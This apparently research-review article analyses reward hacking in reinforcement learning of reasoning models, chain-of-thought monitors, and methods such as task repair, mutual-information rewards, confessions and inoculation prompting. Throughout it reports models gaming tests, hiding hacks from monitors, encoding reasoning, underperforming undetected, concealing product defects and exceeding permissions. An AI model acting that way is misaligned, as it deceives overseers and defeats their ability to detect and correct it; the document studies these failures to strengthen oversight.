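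*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) illustrates an aligned reward in a controlled study of small models. The researchers generated arithmetic word problems from known chains of calculations, so a program could check every step of a solution. They trained models of 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems with 15 to 20. Adding the step check to the outcome reward raised single-attempt accuracy by 4–5%. Among the blends, a weight of 0.2 on the answer and 0.8 on the steps gave the best balance, but rewarding the answer only if every step was right worked even better.

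The hack in that study was reaching the right number through faulty steps, which the checker could detect directly. Correct steps also lead to correct answers, so the two rewards rarely conflicted. However, part of the gain comes from how the test was scored. It counted a solution as correct only if its steps were also correct, and the step reward had trained the models to produce correct steps. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixed rewards only if the step supervision is of high quality.

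The framework is hard to apply in practice. A monitor penalty conflicts with the tests if they have a loophole. If they have none, honest reasoning earns both rewards, and the penalty does little harm apart from false alarms. Developers usually add a penalty for hacking without knowing which loopholes remain, so to classify the penalty, they need the information that the monitor was supposed to provide.

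The definitions also leave open how much conflict is enough. When honest work and a hack can both pass the tests, honest reasoning about an honest fix earns a high CoT reward and accurately describes a computation that passes, so the penalty is orthogonal under a literal reading. That is probably right for an easy problem, where honest work loses little outcome reward, but the two rewards do conflict on a hard problem where honest work passes 20% of the time and the hack 90%. The framework therefore works best together with an estimate of how much outcome reward a model loses by being honest.

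Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the reasoning is transparent when training starts. That wasn't true in the loan experiment, where the model avoided mentioning nationality from the start. This would explain why reversing the monitor's score, which should have removed the conflict, made no visible difference. The framework also explains little about models whose reasoning became uninformative under a flawed outcome reward alone, as in Yan and Hewitt's study.

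### Should developers mix the two at all?

Some people who discussed OpenAI's result drew a simpler rule from it: process feedback and outcome feedback are each fine alone, but developers shouldn't mix them. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because only a mixture both rewards a hack and penalizes the model for describing it. Outcome reward alone doesn't penalize the description, and approval alone doesn't reward the model for passing tests by hacking.

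The main objection is that even with approval alone, a model can learn to influence how the overseer rates later steps if training counts the approval of those steps. Suppose the model writes a slightly misleading summary of the code at step 3. The overseer rates this summary 0.1 lower than an honest one, but it makes each of the next five steps look better by 0.05. Total approval rises by 0.15, so full-horizon training reinforces the misleading summary even without an outcome reward. With a one-step horizon, the summary only loses 0.1. Approval alone is therefore safe from such plans only if each step's reinforcement ignores later approval.

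Defenders of the rule also worry that pure process feedback can't compete, because it would train a model to imitate its teacher. Critics reply that a model trained for approval learns to produce the work its overseer likes best, which may be better than anything the overseer could have written, since judging work is often easier than doing it. Approval might be the better signal where no reliable outcome measure exists. For example, someone who can't write a good story may still recognize the better of two ideas for one. The critics' reply is strongest where the overseer can see why a step is good, and weaker in programming, where a model trained only on approval can't learn from test results.

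The rule also forbids some mixtures that seem harmless. Zhang and colleagues mixed step approval with outcome reward and got better solutions. MONA also mixes them, since each step earns its own immediate reward plus approval. Farquhar and colleagues object specifically to spreading step rewards over the whole attempt in the usual way. They argue that this teaches a model to follow a process that looks good and earns a high outcome reward. If a hack can meet both conditions, training will favor it, and the step rewards will have made it harder to detect.

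A proposal from the same discussions is meant to keep the benefits of both open reasoning and step approval. At each step, the model first reasons privately about how to win the overseer's approval, then presents a finished step, which is all the overseer scores. Training uses a one-step horizon, so the model has no incentive to prepare a hack for later. If it plans to deceive the overseer within a single step, a separate monitor, whose verdict never enters the reward, may detect the plan in the private reasoning.

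The proposal appears to be untested, and it has the same problem as penalizing only the answer. Reward for the judged step also reinforces the private reasoning before it, so training may favor less frank reasoning. Reward targeting, the earlier remedy, is less useful here because in a task where approval is the only reward, withholding it from the update to the private reasoning would leave no reward to train that reasoning.

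### Where OpenAI's result carries over

OpenAI's experiment combined a monitor that saw only the reasoning, a hack that passed the tests more easily than honest work, and a single reward that reinforced the whole attempt. Changing any of these would change the incentive, though each change leaves some other way to cheat. These are predictions from the analysis above, since OpenAI didn't test the variations:

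| Change to the setup | Effect on the incentive to hide | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor also sees the edits | An edited test draws a flag whatever the reasoning contains | Hacks whose code looks innocent |
| The tests have no loophole | Honest reasoning can earn both rewards | False alarms on honest work |
| Training counts only the current step's reward | The final test result no longer reinforces earlier reasoning | Hacks within one step, and persuasive explanations |
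| The overseer's score gets more weight | A smaller objection is enough to stop a hack | Useless work that impresses the overseer |
| The overseer scores the edits and never sees the reasoning | Leaving the hack out of the reasoning no longer avoids a penalty directly | Disguised edits, and indirect effects on the reasoning |

The weight on approval matters least when the overseer can't tell the hack from honest work. In DeepMind's test-writing task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the score for the tests a tenth of the weight of the reward for code. Because the scorer ignored coverage, a larger weight would have reinforced trivial tests at least as strongly as good ones.

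That task also shows where OpenAI's result doesn't transfer. The approval judged the tests themselves, and no reward depended on how the model explained them. The model had no need to conceal trivial tests because they already met the standard. If the scorer had penalized poor coverage, a model might have learned to write tests that only appeared to cover the problem. The disguise would have been in its actions, so a monitor reading its unscored reasoning could still have caught it.

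Farquhar and colleagues describe how this might look in a more capable agent. A developer trains the agent to make money using a computer, and it discovers it can send phishing emails carrying ransomware. A basic scanner detects the malicious code as it leaves the machine. If the developer includes the scanner's result in the reward and trains over the full horizon, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra reward unless the overseer saw some reason to approve of it, so training wouldn't favor the disguise even if nobody had anticipated it.

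## What can be done about cheating without penalizing the reasoning?

If developers keep the monitor's verdict on the reasoning out of the reward, they still have to deal with the cheating it finds. Some methods use the monitor's flags in other ways. Others reward the model for openness or change its instructions during training. An ideal method would reduce cheating and keep the reasoning informative without unacceptable drawbacks, but most of these do only part of that. Monitoring activations instead of text doesn't avoid the problem, because models can also learn to game penalties based on activations.

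### Repairing the tasks

In OpenAI's frontier run, engineers used the monitor's flags to find loopholes and then closed them. Baker and colleagues say their researchers noticed the exit(0) hack at about the same time as the monitor flagged it, while the monitor flagged the SkipTest hack before they noticed it. People would probably have caught both soon anyway, because each worked in nearly every task. The flags were probably more useful for hacks that worked on only a few tasks. For example, the model wrote stubs where the tests covered too little, and some of its programs read the test files to extract the expected values. Each suggests a repair, such as adding tests or blocking access to a file.

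Once the loophole is fixed, the hack earns no reward whether or not the model mentions it, so the model gains nothing by leaving it out of its reasoning. MONA leaves the loophole in place but removes the reward for earlier steps that prepare a hack.

Correcting the reward prevented most of the hacking in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Anwar and colleagues trained some models on their three flawed rewards and others on corrected versions. The corrected reward included the hidden test in Python, accepted only right answers in math, and used a language model to check that each Lean statement matched the original theorem. By the end of training, the hacking rate was 96% with the flawed reward and 7% with the corrected one in Python, 99% and 3% in math, and 85% and 7% in Lean. The remaining few percent earned no reward under the corrected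 versions and are probably mostly honest mistakes that would have passed the flawed check. This is the best case, because the researchers had built the loopholes themselves and knew how to close them.

In a real training run, engineers can repair only the loopholes someone finds. Baker and colleagues warn that if a model already commits some hacks without mentioning them, repairing only the flagged tasks could gradually reinforce those hacks. Suppose 1,000 tasks contain a loophole, and the model describes its hack in 950 of them but never in the other 50. After engineers repair the 950, cheating earns reward only on the 50 tasks where the reasoning doesn't reveal it.

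This pressure should still be much weaker than the pressure from a penalty, because a single flag can lead engineers to fix the loophole. Suppose the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each cheat, independently of the others, and the model cheats on a task 64 times. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. So a monitor that is far too weak to deter cheating through a penalty can still reveal the loophole. But if the model never mentions a hack in its reasoning, more attempts don't help, and engineers need a check that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as a hidden test.

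The main drawback is the human effort required. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, 100,000 honest attempts would produce 3,000 flags to investigate, although engineers could group them by task. The work may also get harder, since Baker and colleagues report anecdotally that models found more complex and less detectable hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning.

### Dropping flagged attempts

A developer can automate more of the response to cheating by deleting flagged attempts from the training data, so that the model is neither rewarded nor punished for them. This still selects for cheating that the monitor misses, even though it seems gentler than a penalty.

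The earlier three-strategy example shows how. Take 1,000 attempts with the same starting mixture, pass rates and flag rates:

| Strategy | Attempts | Left after dropping flags | Average reward of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 300 | 291 | 0.20 |
| Open cheating | 690 | 34.5 | 0.95 |
| Unspoken cheating | 10 | 9.5 | 0.90 |

The remaining 335 attempts have an average reward of about 0.30. Honest work earns less than that, so training makes it less likely from the start. Under OpenAI's penalty, training on the same mixture made honest work more likely at first, because the flagged cheats stayed in the data with a reward of 0 and lowered the average.

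A penalty like OpenAI's reduces the average reward for cheating, while dropping flagged attempts reduces how many cheats are rewarded but leaves the full reward for each one the monitor misses. If the monitor catches 95% of open cheating, training reinforces open cheating about a twentieth as much as it would without the filter, but reinforces unspoken cheating almost as much as before. A developer who stops training early might see little cheating, but training favors hacks as long as they pass more often than honest work and the monitor misses some of them.

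The experiments with code monitors broadly fit this. Dropping flagged attempts generally prevented hacking less well than penalizing them, but it avoided the shifts in activations that penalties caused. It also wastes computation, since it discards about two thirds of the attempts in the example. When a developer uses rejection sampling to filter a finished model's attempts, hacks that the monitor misses still get through, but the filtering doesn't train the model to produce more of them.

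### Showing users a summary

Developers also have reasons unrelated to cheating to train a model's reasoning. If users can read the reasoning, it has to comply with the developer's usage policies. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help making a dangerous chemical, where the model might write out hazardous details before it decides to refuse. Training the reasoning to comply would remove those details, but it could also teach the model to leave harmful intentions out of its reasoning.

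Baker and colleagues suggest having a separate model write a summary for users, so that the reasoning itself doesn't have to be presentable. They add that showing only summaries probably makes it harder for others to train a copy of the model on its reasoning. Summaries remove one motive for penalizing the text that the monitor reads, though they don't directly reduce cheating.

Training on users' choices between two answers still puts some pressure on the reasoning if summaries of the reasoning affect those choices. If one summary admits that the model skipped a check and the other doesn't, users may prefer the second answer, and training on that choice would reinforce the less candid reasoning behind it. A developer could avoid this by collecting preferences from people who see only the answers. Training the answers to follow policy can still affect the reasoning through shared weights.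 Using separate models for reasoning and answering would prevent that.

It matters that another model writes the summary. In the Qwen3 experiments by Mitrani and colleagues, the model in training wrote its own summaries, and penalizing them made its reasoning less open. A separate summarizer makes the system more expensive to run and may leave out something a user would want to know.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

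Anwar and colleagues say that adding a reward for informative reasoning effectively prevents obfuscation, even when training against a monitor. The reward is based on a score that is high when an output is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the average of the 16 reasonings sampled for the same prompt, so it estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. Training divides the score by the output's length so that longer outputs don't earn more, then multiplies the result by a number a, caps it at a number b, and adds it to the other rewards.

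The average includes the output's probability after its own reasoning, so it is at least a sixteenth of that probability. The score therefore cannot exceed ln 16, or about 2.77, before it is divided by length. Calculating the scores for each prompt takes 256 probabilities, one for each pairing of an output with a reasoning.

In the Python task, passing the visible tests earned a reward of 1. The monitor added 1 for reasoning it accepted and subtracted 1 for reasoning it flagged. A hack that the monitor caught therefore earned 0, and an honest failure with accepted reasoning earned 1, before the new term, which could add at most 0.5. The model trained on these rewards without the new term still learned to hide its hacks. This weakens the objection that OpenAI saw hiding only because caught cheating earned no less than honest failure under its reward.

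The new reward applies to all information about the output, whether or not it concerns cheating. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y whether the output is a hack. The mutual information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

To detect hacks, a monitor needs reasoning that shows whether the model will hack. Suppose the reasoning determines whether a program uses a loop or recursion, but the model decides whether to hack independently of that reasoning. The reasoning earns a reward because it predicts the program fairly well, but it reveals nothing about the hack.

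Anwar and colleagues also prove that the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information about hacking that the reasoning carries, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If it carries 0.02 nats, it can add at most 20 percentage points. More encouragingly, they prove that if training adds information to the reasoning without removing any, no property of the output becomes harder to predict and at least one becomes easier. They acknowledge that real training may not satisfy this condition.

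### Does the new reward keep hacks visible?

These are the results at the end of training for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The last column is 100% minus the hacking rate, which is the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

| Task | Reward | Hacking | Genuine solutions | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy with no flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Flawed reward only | 96% | 3% | 92% | 4% |
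| Python | Plus monitor penalty | 72% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Python | Plus penalty and mutual information | 12% | 71% | 89% | 88% |
| Python | Corrected reward | 7% | 78% | 92% | 93% |
| Math | Flawed reward only | 99% | 1% | 32% | 1% |
| Math | Plus monitor penalty | 97% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Math | Plus penalty and mutual information | 1% | 19% | 94% | 99% |
| Math | Corrected reward | 3% | 24% | 90% | 97% |
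| Lean | Flawed reward only | 85% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean | Plus monitor penalty | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean | Plus penalty and mutual information | 26% | 23% | 51% | 74% |
| Lean | Corrected reward | 7% | 34% | 79% | 93% |

There is strong evidence that adding the mutual-information term reduces cheating. Hacking was far lower with the term than with the penalty alone in all three tasks. This was also true for Google's Gemma-4-12B on the Lean task, where the hacking rate was 98% with the penalty alone and 18% with the term added.

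The evidence that the monitor can still catch the remaining hacks is much weaker. In Python, about 11.9% of attempts were hacks and the monitor made errors on about 11.1% of attempts, so its recall could be anywhere from about 7% (if every error was a missed hack) to 100% (if every error was a false alarm). In math and Lean, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been more accurate. The first Python row is more informative because the model hacked 96% of the time, so the monitor must have caught at least 92% of the hacks to reach 92% accuracy.

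Other results suggest that the errors may be mostly false alarms. In Python runs with a smaller Qwen model and no monitor penalty, the term generally reduced missed hacks and increased false alarms. Coverage scores also rose in all three tasks, from 0.8 to 2.6 out of 4 in Python. But in the math task, the penalty alone had also raised coverage scores while the monitor got worse. The researchers would need to report the monitor's recall on the remaining hacks to settle the question.

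Anwar and colleagues checked whether the models had copied their outputs into their reasoning. In Lean, the reasoning contained the complete output 53% of the time, and never did under the corrected reward. Removing the copied passages only changed the monitor's accuracy from 51.2% to 51.6%. The researchers think the model was drafting statements before submitting them, and it did correct itself more often than the other models. But we can conclude little from the accuracy figure, because deleting text wouldn't affect a monitor that was already making poor use of it.

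The choice of monitor also affected the results. When the researchers used a Llama model as the monitor in the math task and described the loophole in its instructions, the penalty alone kept hacking low in two of three runs. In the third, the model being trained learned to evade the monitor. Hacking stayed near zero when they added the mutual-information term. But a developer who knows the loophole well enough to describe it could usually fix the task instead.

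Models trained with the term produced fewer genuine solutions than models trained on the corrected reward, and their reasoning was about 1.5 times as long in Python, 1.9 times in math and 5.1 times in Lean. The term also needs careful tuning. With a smaller Qwen model, a low cap left too much hacking, while a high cap produced useless outputs that scored well on mutual information. The right values of a and b differed between models.

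### Private codes

The score uses the trained model's own probabilities, so it also rewards reasoning that only that model can interpret. If the model developed a private code in which one harmless word meant "return the expected answers", its reasoning would predict the output very well under its own probabilities, but a monitor would see only the harmless word.

Anwar and colleagues tested this risk with simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. They rewarded the model for getting the right answer while leading the monitor to predict a wrong one. Clear reasoning can't earn both rewards, whereas in the Python task a genuine solution with clear reasoning can pass both the tests and the monitor.

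Without the mutual-information term, a model with 3 billion parameters fooled the monitor almost every time by skipping steps. Its own accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, because it made mistakes on the steps it didn't write down. The researchers then added the term in five runs:

- In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved the equations with clear, much longer reasoning.
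- In three, it skipped fewer steps but sometimes wrote down mistakes that it ignored in its answer, which misled the monitor.
- In one, it developed heavily encoded reasoning. This run had by far the highest mutual-information score, but the model became bad at solving equations.

The monitor in the last run had instructions to tolerate missing steps, so skipping them no longer worked as well. The same instructions had the opposite effect on a larger model with 7 billion parameters. With the original instructions, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of that model's reasoning despite the mutual-information term. With the new ones, the term almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy. (The researchers counted only runs that followed the required format, since some models evaded the monitor by reasoning outside the marked section.)

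The term helps most when an honest solution exists that satisfies every reward. If no such solution exists, the term still discourages the model from skipping steps, but it can encourage the model to encode its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the probabilities with the monitor's model instead, so that text the monitor can't decode earns nothing, but they haven't tested this.

### Restoring reasoning after training

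An earlier version of *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proposed using the same mutual-information reward in a separate stage after ordinary training. In this stage, the model earns that reward minus β times a measure of how far its outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The stage doesn't use the tests or the monitor.

Anwar and colleagues applied it to the Python model that had hacked the most under the monitor penalty. The monitor's accuracy recovered to about 79%, roughly its level before reinforcement learning, and hacking fell below its original level. In another experiment, they first trained GPT-OSS 120B to shorten its median reasoning length from 886 tokens to 256. Coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra stage restored most of the lost coverage, bringing it to 0.86, but reversed much of the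 shortening by raising the median to 598 tokens.

The most striking result involved a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. Its training documents described a company policy of concealment and a monitor that checked the reasoning for signs of it. Before the extra stage, the model denied known defects in 76% of cases, and the monitor's accuracy was 73%. After 200 steps of the stage, the denials stopped and accuracy rose to 100%. This is good evidence that the stage restored honest behavior. It doesn't show that the monitor got better at catching lies, because the model had stopped telling them.

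The stage also changed behavior that its reward didn't target. Qwen3-32B complied with requests for harmful or deceptive actions 34% of the time before the stage and 5% to 12% of the time afterward. The share of reasoning that mentioned being in a test rose from 12% to 28% at one value of β but fell to 7% at another. These side effects may be welcome, but a developer couldn't have predicted them from the reward. The later revision of the paper omits these experiments.

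### Training a model to report its own cheating

Another approach is to ask the model whether it cheated after it finishes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. These reports give developers another source of information, which could be valuable when the output looks correct, but they don't reduce the reward for cheating.

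Whether training favors honest reports depends on how much reward the model loses by admitting a hack. Suppose a hack earns 1 and an accurate report earns another 0.5. If the model keeps the reward for the hack after admitting it, it gets 1.5 for admitting the hack and 1 for denying it. If the developer cancels the reward for any hack the model admits, the model gets 0.5 for admitting it and still gets 1 for denying it. This is a monitor penalty in another form, and it trains the model to deny its hacks. The developer would do better to use admissions to find and fix faulty tasks.

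The grader also has to determine whether the model cheated. If it detects a share q of the hacks and rewards reports that agree with its verdict, an admission earns the bonus with probability q and a denial earns it with probability 1 − q. Training then favors honesty only if the grader catches more than half of the hacks. A grader can easily do this for planted loopholes, but with subtle hacks the method could train the model to deny the cheating that nobody else can find. Letting the grader read the report before it checks the work should help, since confirming a specific admission is easier than discovering a hack.

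Verbalization fine-tuning targets the model's reasoning instead of a later report. Before reinforcement learning, the developer trains the model on examples whose reasoning states that the model is relying on a hint or shortcut. If the model later finds a hack, it is more likely to describe it, and outcome reward reinforces the description along with the hack. This would make cheating easier to catch but no less common. The habit might also fade, since Yan and Hewitt found that flawed outcome rewards can make reasoning uninformative even when the reasoning isn't penalized. A developer would need to measure the monitor's recall again after reinforcement learning.

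### Permitting the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that a hack is allowed. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a program but mistakenly rewards it for editing the tests. If the developer has told the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this environment, the hack still earns reward, but the model no longer learns that breaking instructions does.

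Inoculation prompting addresses emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in others. Anthropic's researchers used it against this problem in their November 2025 work on reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models that hacked under inoculation prompts scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never hacked.

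The same paper tested whether a trained belief could replace the prompt. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The trained model expressed this belief much more often than the original, even under adversarial prompting and in debate, and described its own hacks more favorably. But the training did not protect it against misalignment from reward hacking. The prompt's protection seems to depend on giving permission while the hack is being rewarded, rather than on the model's stated beliefs about hacking.

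*Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model trained with an inoculation prompt might learn to misbehave only when it sees similar instructions. It would then do well on ordinary tests, which lack those instructions, but misbehave when a user happened to write something similar. Developers should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the training prompts.

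Inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to hack, doesn't reduce hacking during training and could well increase it. The model has less reason to hide a hack that its instructions allow, but only if nothing else in the reward penalizes reasoning that describes the hack. The method is most useful for loopholes that engineers haven't found, because it may limit the wider harm from hacks that earn reward in the meantime.

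### Comparing the methods

The case for repairing the tasks is strongest, because repair removes the reward for cheating and puts very little pressure on the reasoning. But developers can only fix the loopholes they find. The other methods mostly help find more loopholes or limit the damage from those that remain.

| Method | Does cheating fall? | Does the reasoning stay informative? | Main costs and risks |
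|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing flagged tasks | Yes, sharply, once engineers close the loophole | Mostly, with slight selection for hacks that the monitor misses | Human effort, and loopholes that nobody finds |
| Dropping flagged attempts | Sometimes, but usually less than with a penalty | At risk, because unflagged hacks keep their full reward | Discarded attempts |
| Showing users summaries | No direct effect | Yes, if user preferences don't depend on the summaries | A second model to run |
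| Mutual-information reward | Yes, from 72% to 12% in Python compared with the penalty alone | Probably better, but the monitor's recall on the remaining hacks is unclear | Fewer genuine solutions than with a corrected reward, longer reasoning, and possible private codes |
| Self-reports and verbalization fine-tuning | No direct effect | Should improve, if admissions cost the model nothing | A grader that knows when the model cheated, or suitable training examples |
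| Inoculation prompting | No, and it may rise during training | Less reason to hide a permitted hack | Misbehavior that returns when a prompt resembles the training instructions |

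## Do AI developers keep their reward signals away from the reasoning?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies against letting graders score the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and both have disclosed accidentally breaking them while training released models. These policies are stricter than OpenAI's March 2025 advice, which did not rule out light pressure on the reasoning.

### What researchers asked developers to do

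In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published a joint position paper. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe readable reasoning as a safety opportunity that developers could easily lose. They ask frontier developers to do three things:

- develop standard evaluations of monitorability
- publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models
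- use the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, for instance by going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training

Korbak and colleagues think a developer might justifiably train on the reasoning in some cases, for example if process supervision dramatically improves a model's alignment and slightly reduces its monitorability. They take no position on whether users should see the raw reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but the developer would then be under pressure to make it look safe.

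The researchers wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind researchers warn that changes to reinforcement learning rewards could make reasoning unreadable, but this is also a research finding rather than a company policy.

OpenAI has since done much of what the position paper asked. On its alignment research blog, it released data and code for its monitorability evaluations and added results to the system cards of older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

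### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI's guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that hack their training environments. Together, the two rules amount to output-only supervision, which the earlier experiments showed can still make the reasoning less open. OpenAI calls these initial guidelines and expects to revise them.

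Anthropic says in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that it doesn't train against monitors that read the chain of thought or activations, with two exceptions discussed below. It does monitor training, and when the monitor finds a reward hack, Anthropic tries to fix the faulty environment instead of penalizing the flagged attempts.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitor could catch disguised reward hacks. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic hacks. The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of the detected hacks to make them look less suspicious. After one rewrite, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically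 harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. That argument holds only while the monitor stays out of the reward, since reinforcement learning against the monitor would give a model far more than 50 chances to adapt.

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes exceeded their permissions or took destructive shortcuts in internal use. Anthropic responded with new training environments that penalize this behavior and give no reward for completing the task. In these environments, unlike in OpenAI's penalty experiment, a model earns no reward by taking the shortcut covertly.

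### When graders saw the reasoning by mistake

A policy of hiding the reasoning depends on every training environment implementing it correctly. These are the disclosed technical errors:

| Models | Training exposed | What the developer examined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end | Anthropic disclosed the error in the system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview | Use of unreadable reasoning, and ability to keep secrets |
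| Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability before and after |

The 8% error gave reward code, including some models trained on human preferences, access to the reasoning in computer-use tasks, office tasks and a few science and mathematics environments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes an earlier exposure, which affected Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities within Anthropic about whether to avoid training on reasoning at all.

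Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught the 8% error with little effort. Someone who read exactly what the graders received in 100 random episodes would have had a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought. The smaller error, at a rate of 0.01%, is much harder to find this way, because an inspector would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. For such cases, Redwood suggests an automated test in which a developer changes only the reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

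OpenAI found its errors by building a system that detects training on the chain of thought and applying it to past training runs. Before OpenAI disclosed these errors, Redwood had praised the company for apparently avoiding them, partly because models such as o3 wrote so openly in their reasoning about misbehaving. This openness therefore seems to be weak evidence that graders did not see a model's reasoning.

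### How reassuring is it to find no damage?

OpenAI gave two main reasons to think its accidental grading did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

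Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence. It rules out a large effect, which would have been plausible beforehand, but not a small one that training amplified. Verdicts given with and without the reasoning matched about as often as those of two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. If those two disagreed 3% of the time, for example, nobody would notice a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Even 1% could affect a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of that training used the affected grader, and the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of those cases, about 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on the reasoning.

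Rare admissions are the hardest to check. Suppose a model originally mentioned a troubling goal in one response out of 1,000. Even if training had not suppressed these admissions, a test of 1,000 responses would contain none about 37% of the time, so finding none would be only weak evidence of suppression. A developer would need about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one admission from an unaffected model, and would have to know what to look for.

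OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one applied the pressure to more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model, and the experiments didn't change the properties the researchers measured. Redwood finds this compelling evidence about those properties, but not about rare admissions of bad goals. It puts the chance that the accident suppressed such admissions at roughly 3%, and says OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Even if the accident did suppress them, Redwood expects the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The larger loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals.

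Anthropic's evidence about its own accident is less informative. Mythos Preview did just as well when Anthropic's researchers replaced its mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on a private code in the wording. But on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor, it succeeded in 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The company interprets this as a modest improvement in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains, and says it doesn't know how much the exposure affected the model. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with a model trained without the error, which rules out Opus 4.6 because the same error affected it.

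Outsiders also have to trust the developer's account. Redwood found OpenAI's case reasonable if readers give the company the benefit of the doubt, but not convincing if they assume it might report selectively. Independent access would help, and in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavorable.

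### Why did GPT-6 Astra become harder to monitor?

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning, which suggests that the evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

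Astra's monitorability fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations as well as in the adversarial tests that the overview emphasizes, according to the system card as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card calls the decrease in the standard evaluations "substantial". As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated that struggle as reassuring.

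OpenAI doesn't attribute the fall to a monitor penalty, and several other causes are possible. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues studied two abilities that could make models harder to monitor: reasoning without a chain of thought, and controlling the content of the chain of thought. Better text prediction by the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over its content. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

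A model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning it has to write down. Korbak and colleagues explain that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written reasoning. A looped Transformer, however, runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so a model with 100 layers that ran them four times could take up to 400 steps in a row without writing anything.

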